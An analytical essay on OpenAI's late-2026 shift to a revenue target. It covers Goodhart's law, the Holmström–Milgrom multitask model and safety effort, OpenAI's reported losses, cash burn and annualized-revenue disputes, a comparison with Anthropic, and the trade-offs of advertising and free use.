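Critics of OpenAI's restructuring begin with the people who control the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website its critics published in October 2026, argues that the overlap between the boards of the Foundation and the business creates a structural conflict of interest. The Foundation's first duty is to the mission, while the business has strong incentives to maximize investors' returns. The critics conclude that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, even though the law requires it. They wrote before the memo and were discussing directors, not project teams. A revenue target could bring the same conflict into everyday decisions, and the argument then runs:

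1. OpenAI can count sales, but it cannot easily count accidents it has prevented or benefits to people who pay nothing.
2. Staff put more effort into work that the company counts and rewards.
3. Time, money and computing power spent on one kind of work are not available for another.
4. A strong emphasis on revenue will therefore draw resources away from safety and the mission, even if nobody intends it.

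The first and third premises are hard to dispute. Two ideas from economics support the second.

#### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, whose past relationship with interest rates had looked stable enough to guide policy before it failed. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article about audits of British universities.

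The law covers several different failures, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The best known is gaming, where people raise the number without doing what it was meant to encourage. A sales team might persuade customers to sign in December instead of January, which improves this year's figures but not the business. Another failure occurs when a link that normally holds breaks at extremes. Customers may usually spend more on a chatbot because it is more useful to them, but past some point they may spend more because it has become good at keeping them dependent. A third comes from mistaking a sign for a cause. Pressing people to buy more does not make them satisfied, even though satisfied customers may buy more.

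The fourth failure can occur even when every forecast is honest. If ten teams propose projects that are each actually worth $100 million, and their forecasts vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $30 million, the highest forecast will average about $146 million. A manager who picks the project with the highest forecast therefore tends to pick the most overestimated one, and the problem grows with the number of proposals and the size of the errors. Time-discounted revenue is vulnerable to this problem because it consists of forecasts.

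Goodhart's law applies to user counts too, and Brockman's complaint about proxy metrics is close to it. But if the goal is the mission, revenue is also a proxy. Someone still has to turn it into a benefit for humanity, and a team can increase revenue without anyone doing that.

#### The Holmström and Milgrom model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding people on one measure can draw their effort away from work it doesn't capture. This differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns the measure itself. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores would spend more time on the basic skills that tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which tests do not capture well. Pupils could be worse off even if the scores were accurate.

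A simple version of their model has one employee and two tasks. The employee chooses an amount of effort s for sales, which the company can measure, and an amount u for safety checks, which it cannot. The employee cares about the work and gets satisfaction m from each unit of effort on either task. The company adds a reward b for each unit of sales effort. The employee then chooses s and u to make this as large as possible:

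**m(s + u) + bs − ½(s² + u²) − ksu**

The third term is the cost of effort, which rises faster as the employee does more of a task. The last term makes the tasks compete. If k is zero, work on sales does not make safety checks any harder. If k is above zero, each hour on one task leaves the employee with less energy for the other. For k between zero and one, the solution for safety effort is:

**u = (m − k(m + b)) ÷ (1 − k²)**

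Safety effort falls as b rises, provided that k is positive. With m = 6 and k = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for sales (b) | Sales effort (s) | Safety effort (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

The employee cares about safety as much in the last row as in the first, but sales have become so rewarding that the employee has no energy left for checks. If the tasks did not compete for energy, safety effort would be 6 in every row.

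The model also shows how strong the reward should be. Let V₁ be the value to the company of a unit of sales effort and V₂ the value of a unit of safety effort. If sales depend only on effort and not on luck, the best reward is:

**b = V₁ − kV₂**

If both values are 6, the best reward is 3, half what the company would offer if it considered only sales. If safety effort is worth 12, the best reward is zero, even though the company can measure sales perfectly. When sales also depend on chance and employees dislike risk, the company lowers the reward further by dividing it by 1 + rσ²(1 − k²), where r is employees' dislike of risk and σ² is the variance that chance adds to measured sales.

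Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the work. They also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to some employees, with strong rewards for results, and the remaining tasks to others without such rewards. A critic of the memo could therefore accept a revenue target for the sales force but object to one for all staff.

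#### How far this reaches OpenAI

The model concerns rewards, but nobody has reported that pay at OpenAI depends on the new measure. Critics can reply that promotion and access to computing power are rewards too. Safety tests, like research, compete with paying customers for chips. Brockman told Thompson that much of the computing power for Astra, the AI model OpenAI launched in September, went into safety and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. That work doesn't count toward the new measure unless somebody forecasts sales from it.

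Other parts of safety are even harder to measure. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described the freedom to raise concerns and work closely with outside experts as "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers a week before they wrote the letter, in October 2026. They were defending open debate rather than criticizing a revenue target, but open debate is a good example of something valuable that revenue doesn't measure.

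The leadership's best answer also comes from Brockman's September interview, in which he described safety, security and alignment as requirements, each with standards that should rise as models become more capable. A requirement works differently from a task in the model. If OpenAI refuses to release any product that fails a safety test, revenue can't make up for a failure, and staff have to do the safety work before they can earn the revenue. A safe product may also sell better, because customers want to trust it. But the requirement only holds if the test detects the dangers that matter and somebody with the power to stop a release is willing to lose the sale.

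### The questions that divide them

Four questions of fact separate these views:

1. Do OpenAI's sales show that the company can pay its way, or can they grow while its finances get worse?
2. Does a revenue target lead staff to build a better business than a target based on users or on what those users get?
3. Do companies cut long-term work when they list their shares?
4. Can the people responsible for safety and the mission at OpenAI get their way when it costs the company revenue?

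## Do OpenAI's sales figures show whether it can pay its way?

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and more than twice that in costs. It could cover the difference because investors had given it plenty of cash. A company is solvent as long as it can pay its debts when they fall due, whether the money comes from customers, savings, lenders or new shareholders. Revenue measures only what customers bring in, so a company can run out of money while its sales are growing fast or stay solvent for years while they shrink.

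### OpenAI's finances since 2025

Press reports on OpenAI's finances mix annualized revenue with the revenue it earned, its operating loss and its cash burn. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. It can differ widely from cash burn because the company may pay a cost long before or after recording it.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the reports on the second and third quarters. Most of the cash figures and forecasts come from *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026), which *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) summarizes in Chinese. The August figure comes from *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026). An asterisk marks a number calculated from other reported figures.

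| Period | Annualized revenue at the end | Revenue earned | Operating loss | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | $13 billion | about $21 billion* | $8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | – | about $5.7 billion* | – | $3.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about $28 billion* | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion without stock pay | – |
| To mid-August 2026 | more than $40 billion | – | – | – |
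| July–September 2026 | almost $50 billion | $10 billion | $10.9 billion without stock pay, $13.5 billion with it | – |
| To the end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | – | – | – |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | – | almost $13 billion | – | – |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | $35 billion | – | $45 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | – | about $105 billion | – | $40 billion |

*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue grew 77% during the third quarter. Since the figure was $50 billion at the end of September, it must have been about $28 billion at the end of June. If it rose evenly between those dates, it averaged $39 billion, which amounts to $9.8 billion in revenue for the quarter. That is very close to the $10 billion OpenAI took in, so the summer's growth was real, whatever the faults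 of the annualized measure.

The two loss figures for the third quarter are also consistent. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the $10.9 billion "adjusted" loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion that the Financial Times reported.

OpenAI's cash burn can be well below its losses or above them. In 2025 its costs exceeded its revenue by $21 billion, but it burned only $8 billion. Such a gap can arise when a company pays staff partly in shares, which is a cost but uses no cash, or when suppliers let it pay later. In 2026 OpenAI began to burn cash faster. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter and would have to burn an average of $13.8 billion in each of the other three to reach $45 billion. That average is more than its adjusted operating loss in either the second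 or the third quarter. 杨 attributes most of the outflow to contracts for computing power and to hardware projects, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. A company that buys equipment or pays a supplier in advance spends the cash at once but records the cost over several years.

In February, OpenAI had expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026. Its sales forecast rose about 16% over the same year, to $35 billion. Anyone who followed only revenue would have thought the company was doing better than planned.

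### How OpenAI calculates annualized revenue

According to Landymore, OpenAI takes what active subscriptions bring in over a period such as a month or a quarter and adds a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent usage.

The usage part of annualized revenue can change quickly. Suppose subscriptions bring in $2 billion a month and customers who pay by use spent $500 million last week. Over a year, that would be $24 billion from subscriptions and $26 billion from usage, for a total of $50 billion. If usage falls to $400 million the following week, annualized revenue drops to $44.8 billion, even if no customer cancels. A large one-off job for a single client can raise it just as fast. The more OpenAI earns from businesses that pay by use, the more its annualized revenue depends on which weeks it uses for the calculation.

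Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its annualized revenue. Other companies that use the measure start from revenue for a quarter, a month or even a single day. In October, after a dispute over what OpenAI's figure included, Mills (2026) argued in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that stock market investors will want actual revenue instead.

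### The missing $20 billion in October

On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Earlier press reports, also based on what OpenAI had told investors, had put it at $68 billion to $70 billion.

Mills traced the higher figure to investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic reports gross revenue for sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI reports only its net share of certain partner sales. OpenAI had recalculated its sales by Anthropic's gross method for the comparison. US accounting rules allow both methods, because the right one depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

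Reports disagree about the dates of the two figures. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) date both to September, but Wheatley writes that the $68 billion figure was already circulating in August. A difference in dates would not explain the gap, because OpenAI's sales were rising quickly and an August figure should have been lower than a September one. If the $68 billion figure is from August, when net annualized revenue was a little over $40 billion, the gap between the two methods was wider than $20 billion.

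It is also hard to see how the partners' cut could explain a $20 billion gap. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to the Reuters analysis. At that rate, OpenAI's partners would have kept about $11 billion even if they had handled all $70 billion of its sales. But many consumers pay OpenAI directly. If those direct payments came to $25 billion, partners handled at most $45 billion and must have kept at least 44% of it to produce the gap.

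OpenAI's partners may keep that much. A partner that runs the models in its own data centers and bills the customer could reasonably expect a far larger share than one that only passes on orders. Alternatively, the higher figure may have included something else, since the person who spoke to Reuters said only that the gap "mainly" came from the attempt at comparison.

Net revenue, the lower figure, is the relevant one for solvency because OpenAI cannot pay its suppliers with money that its partners keep. Operating losses are the same whether revenue is reported gross or net, because gross accounting adds the partners' cut to both revenue and costs.

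### The stall in October and November

The Wall Street Journal reported on December 3, the day of Brockman's memo, that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, so the outlook must have been near $62 billion. OpenAI would have had to grow about 11% a month to reach that by the end of November, or about 7% a month if the outlook was for the end of the year. Landymore writes that insiders told the Journal customers had not increased their spending, and that the insiders largely blamed the reception of GPT-6.2.

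OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified. It told Fortune that the annualized revenue of its business products had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

None of this contradicts the Journal's report. The third quarter ended on September 30, just before the two flat months began, so the doubling in business sales was part of the earlier growth, which nobody disputes. Advertising and cybersecurity sales may well have grown since then. But if total sales were flat, other sales must have fallen by about as much, unless the new businesses are too small to affect a rounded total.

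Consumer sales also grew in the third quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), another Chinese report, attributed about half of sales to businesses and half to consumers. If each contributed $25 billion at the end of September, business sales had risen from about $12 billion in June and consumer sales from about $16 billion. After that, either both stopped growing at about the same time or one fell while the other rose.

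Even with the stall, OpenAI can tell investors that 2026 went as expected, though it would miss its internal target by a fifth. Annualized revenue of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter. Added to the $22.4 billion from the first nine months, that makes $34.9 billion for the year, almost exactly the $35 billion OpenAI forecast to investors.

OpenAI can also report 25% revenue growth for the fourth quarter, from $10 billion to $12.5 billion. All of that increase would come from sales that had already started by the end of September. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, the first quarterly accounts to show zero growth will be those for January to March 2027. Annualized revenue showed the lack of growth sooner in this case, although it is the less reliable measure.

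The forecast for 2027 is much harder to reach. Starting from an annualized $50 billion in December 2026, OpenAI's monthly sales would have to grow by about 11% every month to add up to $105 billion over the year. Annualized revenue would then be about $175 billion in December 2027. OpenAI grew faster than this in the third quarter, when its annualized revenue rose by about 21% a month. But it would have to keep up about half that pace for twelve months, after two months with hardly any growth.

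### How long the cash would last

Forlini puts the money on OpenAI's balance sheet at $130 billion, citing an unnamed source who knows the company's finances. 杨 reports more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. SoftBank's last $10 billion arrived the next day, and OpenAI has raised new money since, so the two figures are not far apart. The $130 billion might include investments that OpenAI could not sell quickly.

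If OpenAI burns $45 billion a year, $130 billion lasts 2.9 years (130 ÷ 45). This result depends heavily on the burn rate, as the table shows for cash counted from early December 2026.

| Cash burn per year | Where the rate comes from | Cash lasts | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | 3.3 years | early 2030 |
| $45 billion | expected total for 2026 | 2.9 years | autumn 2029 |
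| $55 billion | average pace from April to December 2026 | 2.4 years | spring 2029 |
| $95 billion | spending planned for 2027, with sales stuck at $50 billion | 1.4 years | spring 2028 |

The last row adds OpenAI's 2027 revenue forecast of $105 billion to its forecast burn of $40 billion, which implies that it plans to spend about $145 billion. If customers paid only $50 billion, the other $95 billion or so would have to come out of its cash. OpenAI would presumably cut spending first, but it can't cut what it has already promised to pay.

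Earlier in 2026, OpenAI expected its contracts for computing power to cost about $750 billion by 2030. Its revenue plus its cash burn implies total spending of about $80 billion in 2026. Even if all of that went toward these contracts, $670 billion would remain for the following four years, or about $168 billion a year. OpenAI can therefore hold its burn at $45 billion a year only if its revenue grows almost as fast as the payments.

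OpenAI expects its annual cash burn to vary. In a July presentation, it forecast that from 2026 through 2030 it would use $278 billion more cash than it took in. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* links the forecast to the cost of computing capacity for training and running its models. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the next three years, an average of $64 billion a year. On that path, OpenAI's present cash would run out in the spring of 2029, and it would need more than $100 billion in new money to last through 2030. The July forecast may be too low, because it predates the reports of faster spending.

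If OpenAI pays $750 billion for computing power and burns only $278 billion, its customers must supply the other $472 billion, plus whatever it needs for salaries, marketing and other expenses. Revenue is a poor measure of OpenAI's present finances, but the company has no realistic way to meet these commitments without a huge increase in revenue. This supports Brockman's view that the company needs to focus more on sales.

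OpenAI's commitments may not be entirely fixed. Friar says the company commits capital in stages, and a supplier may prefer renegotiating a contract to losing OpenAI as a customer. The $750 billion is an estimate of what OpenAI expected to pay. Its solvency depends on how much it would still owe if it canceled, which the estimate does not show.

### Investors' doubts and the smaller funding round

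OpenAI can also pay its bills with investors' money, as it has for years, but raising that money has become harder. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). It then cut the target to as much as $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and gave investors more time. By early December it had secured about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the newspaper that not a single wealthy client had shown interest.

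At the 2026 burn rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months and $11 billion about three. The round matters more for what it shows about OpenAI's access to money than for the cash itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors complained that the company's finances were opaque and worried about how fast it was spending. They also remembered the October episode. OpenAI seems to have made some investors trust its figures less by presenting its sales in the most favorable way.

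OpenAI can raise large sums by selling a small part of the company, if it can find buyers. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, $20 billion buys only 1.6% of the company. It could raise another $100 billion by selling about 7%. If the valuation fell by half, raising the same $100 billion would dilute existing shareholders by about 14%, which would be painful but would leave the company far from insolvency. The danger is a period when few investors will buy at an acceptable price, because a company with large contracts can't wait for sentiment to improve.

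Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI also plans to borrow in the debt markets, but that none of the major agencies has given it a credit rating, which makes loans expensive. Interest payments would also add to its cash burn.

Revenue growth affects all of this indirectly, because investors pay more for shares in a company whose sales are rising. Growth can therefore keep a company solvent even as its annual losses increase. When growth stops, the company gets less money from customers than it planned and may have to raise more from investors who have just become warier. OpenAI may now be at the start of such a period, though investors had other reasons for caution. AI shares were already falling over concerns about spending and possible regulation, and Anthropic had just sold a huge number of shares.

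### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic published its results on November 2, 2026, in its IPO filing. They are more reliable than the leaked figures for OpenAI because a company is legally responsible for what it says in such a filing. Dina reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

The different treatment of partner sales makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. Reuters found that cloud partners accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that was still true in the third quarter and the partners kept 16%, Anthropic's net revenue was about $15.6 billion. OpenAI's gross sales in September were about 1.4 times its net sales, and at that ratio its $10 billion in net revenue would be $14 billion gross. These estimates are rough, but they put Anthropic ahead on both net and gross revenue.

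| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue as reported | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Revenue if both used OpenAI's method | $10 billion | about $15.6 billion |
| Revenue if both used Anthropic's method | about $14 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |

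OpenAI and Anthropic grew at almost the same rate, so growth alone does not show how much their losses differed. OpenAI lost $1.35 for each dollar of reported revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. Anthropic also took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨.

Whether Anthropic made a profit depends on how profit is measured. Its adjusted operating profit, the revenue left after most operating costs, was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Adjusted figures typically exclude pay in shares. This pay uses no cash, so it does not threaten solvency, but it reduces other shareholders' stake in the company. OpenAI made a large loss whether or not pay in shares is counted.

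Anthropic's results weaken the idea that AI companies must lose money on what they sell. It trains models similar in ability to OpenAI's, buys the same scarce chips and competes for the same business customers, yet it nearly covers its costs. It does not have OpenAI's enormous audience of free users, who add to costs long before they add to revenue. Anthropic's position could also get worse. Mills notes that it has signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of those payments lie ahead. Its growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

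Its IPO in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, after early hopes of $2 trillion. Dina and Faisal report that it raised more than $100 billion, while Landymore gives $81 billion. A listing that raised either amount would cover OpenAI's cash burn for around two years. But investors will be able to compare the two companies' accounts before they buy OpenAI's shares. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless attitudes to AI improve soon.

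Accounts of Anthropic's shares since the IPO conflict. Dina reported in early December that the company's value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, whereas Forlini wrote two days later that the shares were 45% above their IPO price. Anthropic's example is therefore an uncertain guide to what OpenAI's shareholders could expect.

### What share prices showed

OpenAI's shares are not traded on an exchange, but investors can react to news about the company by selling shares in its suppliers. On October 8, after the Financial Times reported the $50 billion figure, Oracle fell by 5.5%, Nvidia by 2.9%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, by 8%. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, lost 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August. Wheatley notes that the market had opened lower before the report came out, and that the losses then accelerated.

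OpenAI's business was no worse on October 8 than on October 7, since it had the same customers and received the same cash from them. The fall suggests that investors had been treating nearly $70 billion as money OpenAI could spend, and now doubted whether it could pay for the capacity it had ordered. Oracle was more exposed than most because it has contracts with OpenAI worth many billions of dollars.

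The losses were larger on December 4, after the Journal reported flat sales. Nvidia fell by 8% and CoreWeave by 12%. South Korea's Kospi index dropped by 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei by 2.7%, according to a Guardian story quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

These falls are weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced difficult questions at a Senate hearing the day before. Chris Beauchamp, an analyst at the trading platform IG, named both events as causes. One day's prices can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's shares hardly moved, so investors may have been more worried about OpenAI and Nvidia than about demand for AI as a whole.

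### Whether growth is closing the gap

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose by $0.8 billion between the second and third quarters, even though it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about $1.24 of extra cost. If that continued, the loss per dollar of revenue would keep shrinking toward 24 cents but never reach zero, and the total loss would keep growing. A falling loss per dollar of revenue therefore doesn't show that a company will ever pay its way.

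OpenAI's extra costs include research on future models, which it would pay for even if nobody new signed up, so they don't show that it loses 24 cents on every new customer. Stan reports that in 2025 OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development and almost $6 billion on sales and marketing. The remaining $9 billion or so covered the computers and staff needed to run the models, and revenue was $13 billion. By this rough estimate, revenue exceeded the cost of running the service by about $4 billion, and the loss came from research and marketing. The estimate could be too favorable if OpenAI counted some of the cost of free users as marketing or research.

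That puts OpenAI in a better position than the skeptics' example of a company that loses money on each customer, because a company can outgrow its research costs if those costs rise more slowly than sales. But in AI the cost of research is not really fixed, because rivals train larger models every year. If OpenAI stopped doing so, its customers could leave for a competitor within months. The reaction to GPT-6.2 shows how quickly a disappointing model can affect sales.

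Price cuts add to the uncertainty. Bloomberg attributed the third quarter's growth partly to "aggressive price cuts", in a story carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The cuts may have paid off if the cost of each answer fell by as much, but otherwise they may have raised revenue at the expense of profit, as in Baumol's account of large firms.

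OpenAI's own plan for 2027 is the best evidence on whether growth is closing the gap between its revenue and its spending. The company expects revenue to rise by $70 billion, from $35 billion to $105 billion, but cash burn to fall by only $5 billion. Planned spending therefore rises by about $65 billion, and each extra dollar of revenue reduces cash burn by about 7 cents. Much of that spending may be on capacity that will earn money in 2028 or later, so the plan could still be a good one, but sales growth in 2027 would not show whether it was.

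## Does a revenue target work better than a user target?

Most of OpenAI's revenue growth in 2026 came from earning more per user. ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion in December, a rise of about a third. Annualized revenue rose from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion at the end of November. Revenue per weekly user therefore rose from about $22 a year to about $42. If it had stayed at $22, the additional users would have added about $7 billion in annualized revenue, but the actual increase was about $30 billion.

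This supports Brockman's view that weekly users are a poor guide to sales. The comparison is rough because the two starting figures are two months apart and some revenue comes from companies that use OpenAI's models without using ChatGPT. But the two measures can also move together. Between August and the end of November, weekly users grew from just over 1 billion to 1.2 billion and annualized revenue grew from just over $40 billion to about $50 billion, so revenue per user hardly changed.

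### From free use to a subscription

Most people start with the free version and use it more as they get used to it. Six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to an OpenAI post summarized in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). These figures overstate how much a typical newcomer's use grows if OpenAI left out people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then.

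OpenAI's paying subscribers rose from about 59 million in February to about 100 million in December, or by 69%, and their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%. OpenAI had reported only 50 million in February, but that figure covered only consumer plans, while the December figure includes business plans, as Faisal points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives the number of paying business users in February as 9 million.

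Brockman wrote that user numbers need a second step before they turn into revenue. He is right, since about 92% of ChatGPT's users have not taken that step by subscribing. But the second step alone does not make a user target wrong. If 8.3% of new users always subscribed at the same price, every project that added users would add revenue in proportion, and both targets would rank projects in the same order. The rankings differ when a project changes the share of users who pay or attracts people who are unusually likely or unlikely to pay.

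A small increase in the share of users who pay would add a lot of revenue. Consumer sales came to roughly $25 billion a year at the end of September, including between $1 billion and $2 billion from advertising. Dividing the rest by 100 million subscribers gives about $230 each per year, though the true average must be higher because some of those subscribers are on business plans. At $230, raising the paying share by one percentage point would add 12 million subscribers and about $2.8 billion a year. OpenAI would need about 145 million new users, subscribing at the present rate, to gain as many subscribers. A team with a user target has no reason to prefer raising the paying share, and might not look for ways to do it.

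### Advertising

Advertising can bring in money from users who never pay. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to American users of its free and lower-cost plans. It promised always to offer a plan without ads but did not rule out ads in other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a newsletter article on the launch.

Ad sales grew quickly from a very low start. Annualized sales were $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*, and OpenAI announced on August 31 in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that they had reached $1 billion. Friar said in early December that they had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026),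 the last figure may reflect a seasonal peak, since brands spend heavily on ads around that day. The $2 billion figure is safer to use until OpenAI reports figures for January or February.

If OpenAI's advertising sales rose evenly between the reported dates and stay at the $3 billion annual pace through December, they will come to about $0.9 billion for 2026. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. An earlier internal projection was closer, at $1 billion for 2026 and $25 billion by 2029, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), a post on a minor technology site. Time-discounted revenue depends on such forecasts, and the April one was nearly three times the $0.9 billion estimate, even though it covered only the rest of the year and the product was already on sale.

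Advertising also earns very little per person. At $3 billion a year, it brings in about $2.70 for each of the 1.1 billion users who don't subscribe, so OpenAI needs about 85 free users to match the revenue from one subscriber. OpenAI could show many more ads. In March, about 85% of people on the free and cheap Go plans were eligible to see them, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, Doolpa reports. OpenAI also kept ads away from users under 18 and from conversations about health or politics.

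It is less clear whether advertisers will pay for more ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that a few days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads did not perform. OpenAI replied with success stories, such as an online shop that made three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. OpenAI chose those examples itself, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of the average advertiser's results.

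In the August announcement, OpenAI also set a different north star for its advertising business: "Protecting the trust people place in ChatGPT remains our North Star." It said it tracked trust and relevance as it expanded, and that both had stayed strong. Three months later, Brockman made revenue the north star for the whole company. The two goals are compatible if OpenAI limits how it earns advertising revenue to protect trust. However, an advertising team under pressure to meet a sales forecast now has a reason to test how many ads people will tolerate.

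### Use at work and business contracts

Friar has described how personal use can lead to business sales. People first used ChatGPT at work for small tasks, such as a draft or a customer email, and then made it part of their daily routine. OpenAI created workplace subscriptions as this use spread through teams. An employer whose staff already know the product needs to train them less, so a large free audience could make a contract easier to win.

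No published figure shows how many contracts start this way, and events in 2026 suggest that a large audience is not enough to win business customers. In the first half of the year, ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users, but OpenAI trailed Anthropic in the business market and Codex attracted limited attention. Business sales grew rapidly only after OpenAI released the model GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, 新浪网 reports. Many of the potential customers were already using ChatGPT, but OpenAI still needed to offer products their employers would buy.

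Anthropic has won business customers without a free audience as large as OpenAI's. A user target therefore makes less sense for OpenAI now that business customers bring in more than half of its revenue.

### Where the two targets agree and conflict

Many of the same projects would help meet either target. A faster or more accurate ChatGPT should attract users and persuade more of them to pay. Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to keep its audience large, because ad revenue depends on how many people see the ads. OpenAI says advertising also helps keep the free version available to more than a billion people. This overlap may be why the company still plans to add weekly users after dropping them as its main measure.

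A revenue target and a user target can conflict over limits on free use. Suppose OpenAI lets free users ask fewer questions a day, and 10% of its 1.1 billion free users leave while 1% subscribe. Weekly users fall by 110 million, so a manager with a user target would reject the plan. The 11 million new subscribers bring in $2.5 billion a year at $230 each, but OpenAI loses the advertising revenue from the 121 million people who left or subscribed, assuming the paid plan has no ads. Whether total revenue rises depends on how much OpenAI earns from advertising per free user.

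| Yearly ad revenue per free user | Gain from new subscribers | Lost ad revenue | Net change in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.70 (pace after Cyber Monday) | $2.5 billion | $0.3 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| $10 | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| $23 (projected $25 billion a year, present audience) | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | −$0.3 billion |

At today's advertising revenue, a manager with a revenue target would readily accept the limit on free use. If OpenAI reaches the $25 billion in advertising revenue projected for 2029 without a larger audience, the limit would slightly reduce revenue, and both targets would favor generous free use. Whether the targets conflict therefore depends largely on the time horizon. A manager planning for the next six months would tighten the limit, but one who believes the 2029 projection would hesitate, because users who leave now may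 not come back.

The forecast should also include people who leave but would have subscribed later. If 8.3% of the 110 million would have subscribed after two years, OpenAI would lose another $2.1 billion a year from then on, which cancels nearly all of the gain in the first row. Time-discounted revenue can include this loss, but only if the team looks far enough ahead and can estimate it. The main advantage of a user target is that it gives the team a reason to keep those future customers without having to forecast what they will pay. Its main fault is that it gives the team just as much reason to keep users who will never bring in any revenue.

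The table also leaves out the computing power that the limit would free, which OpenAI could sell if it has paying customers waiting.

### GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and the autumn stall

The release dates do not fit very well with the usual explanation for OpenAI's uneven autumn, which is that sales rose after it released GPT-6 in September, then flattened because customers disliked GPT-6.2. That explanation would mean that the quality of the models mattered more than any target.

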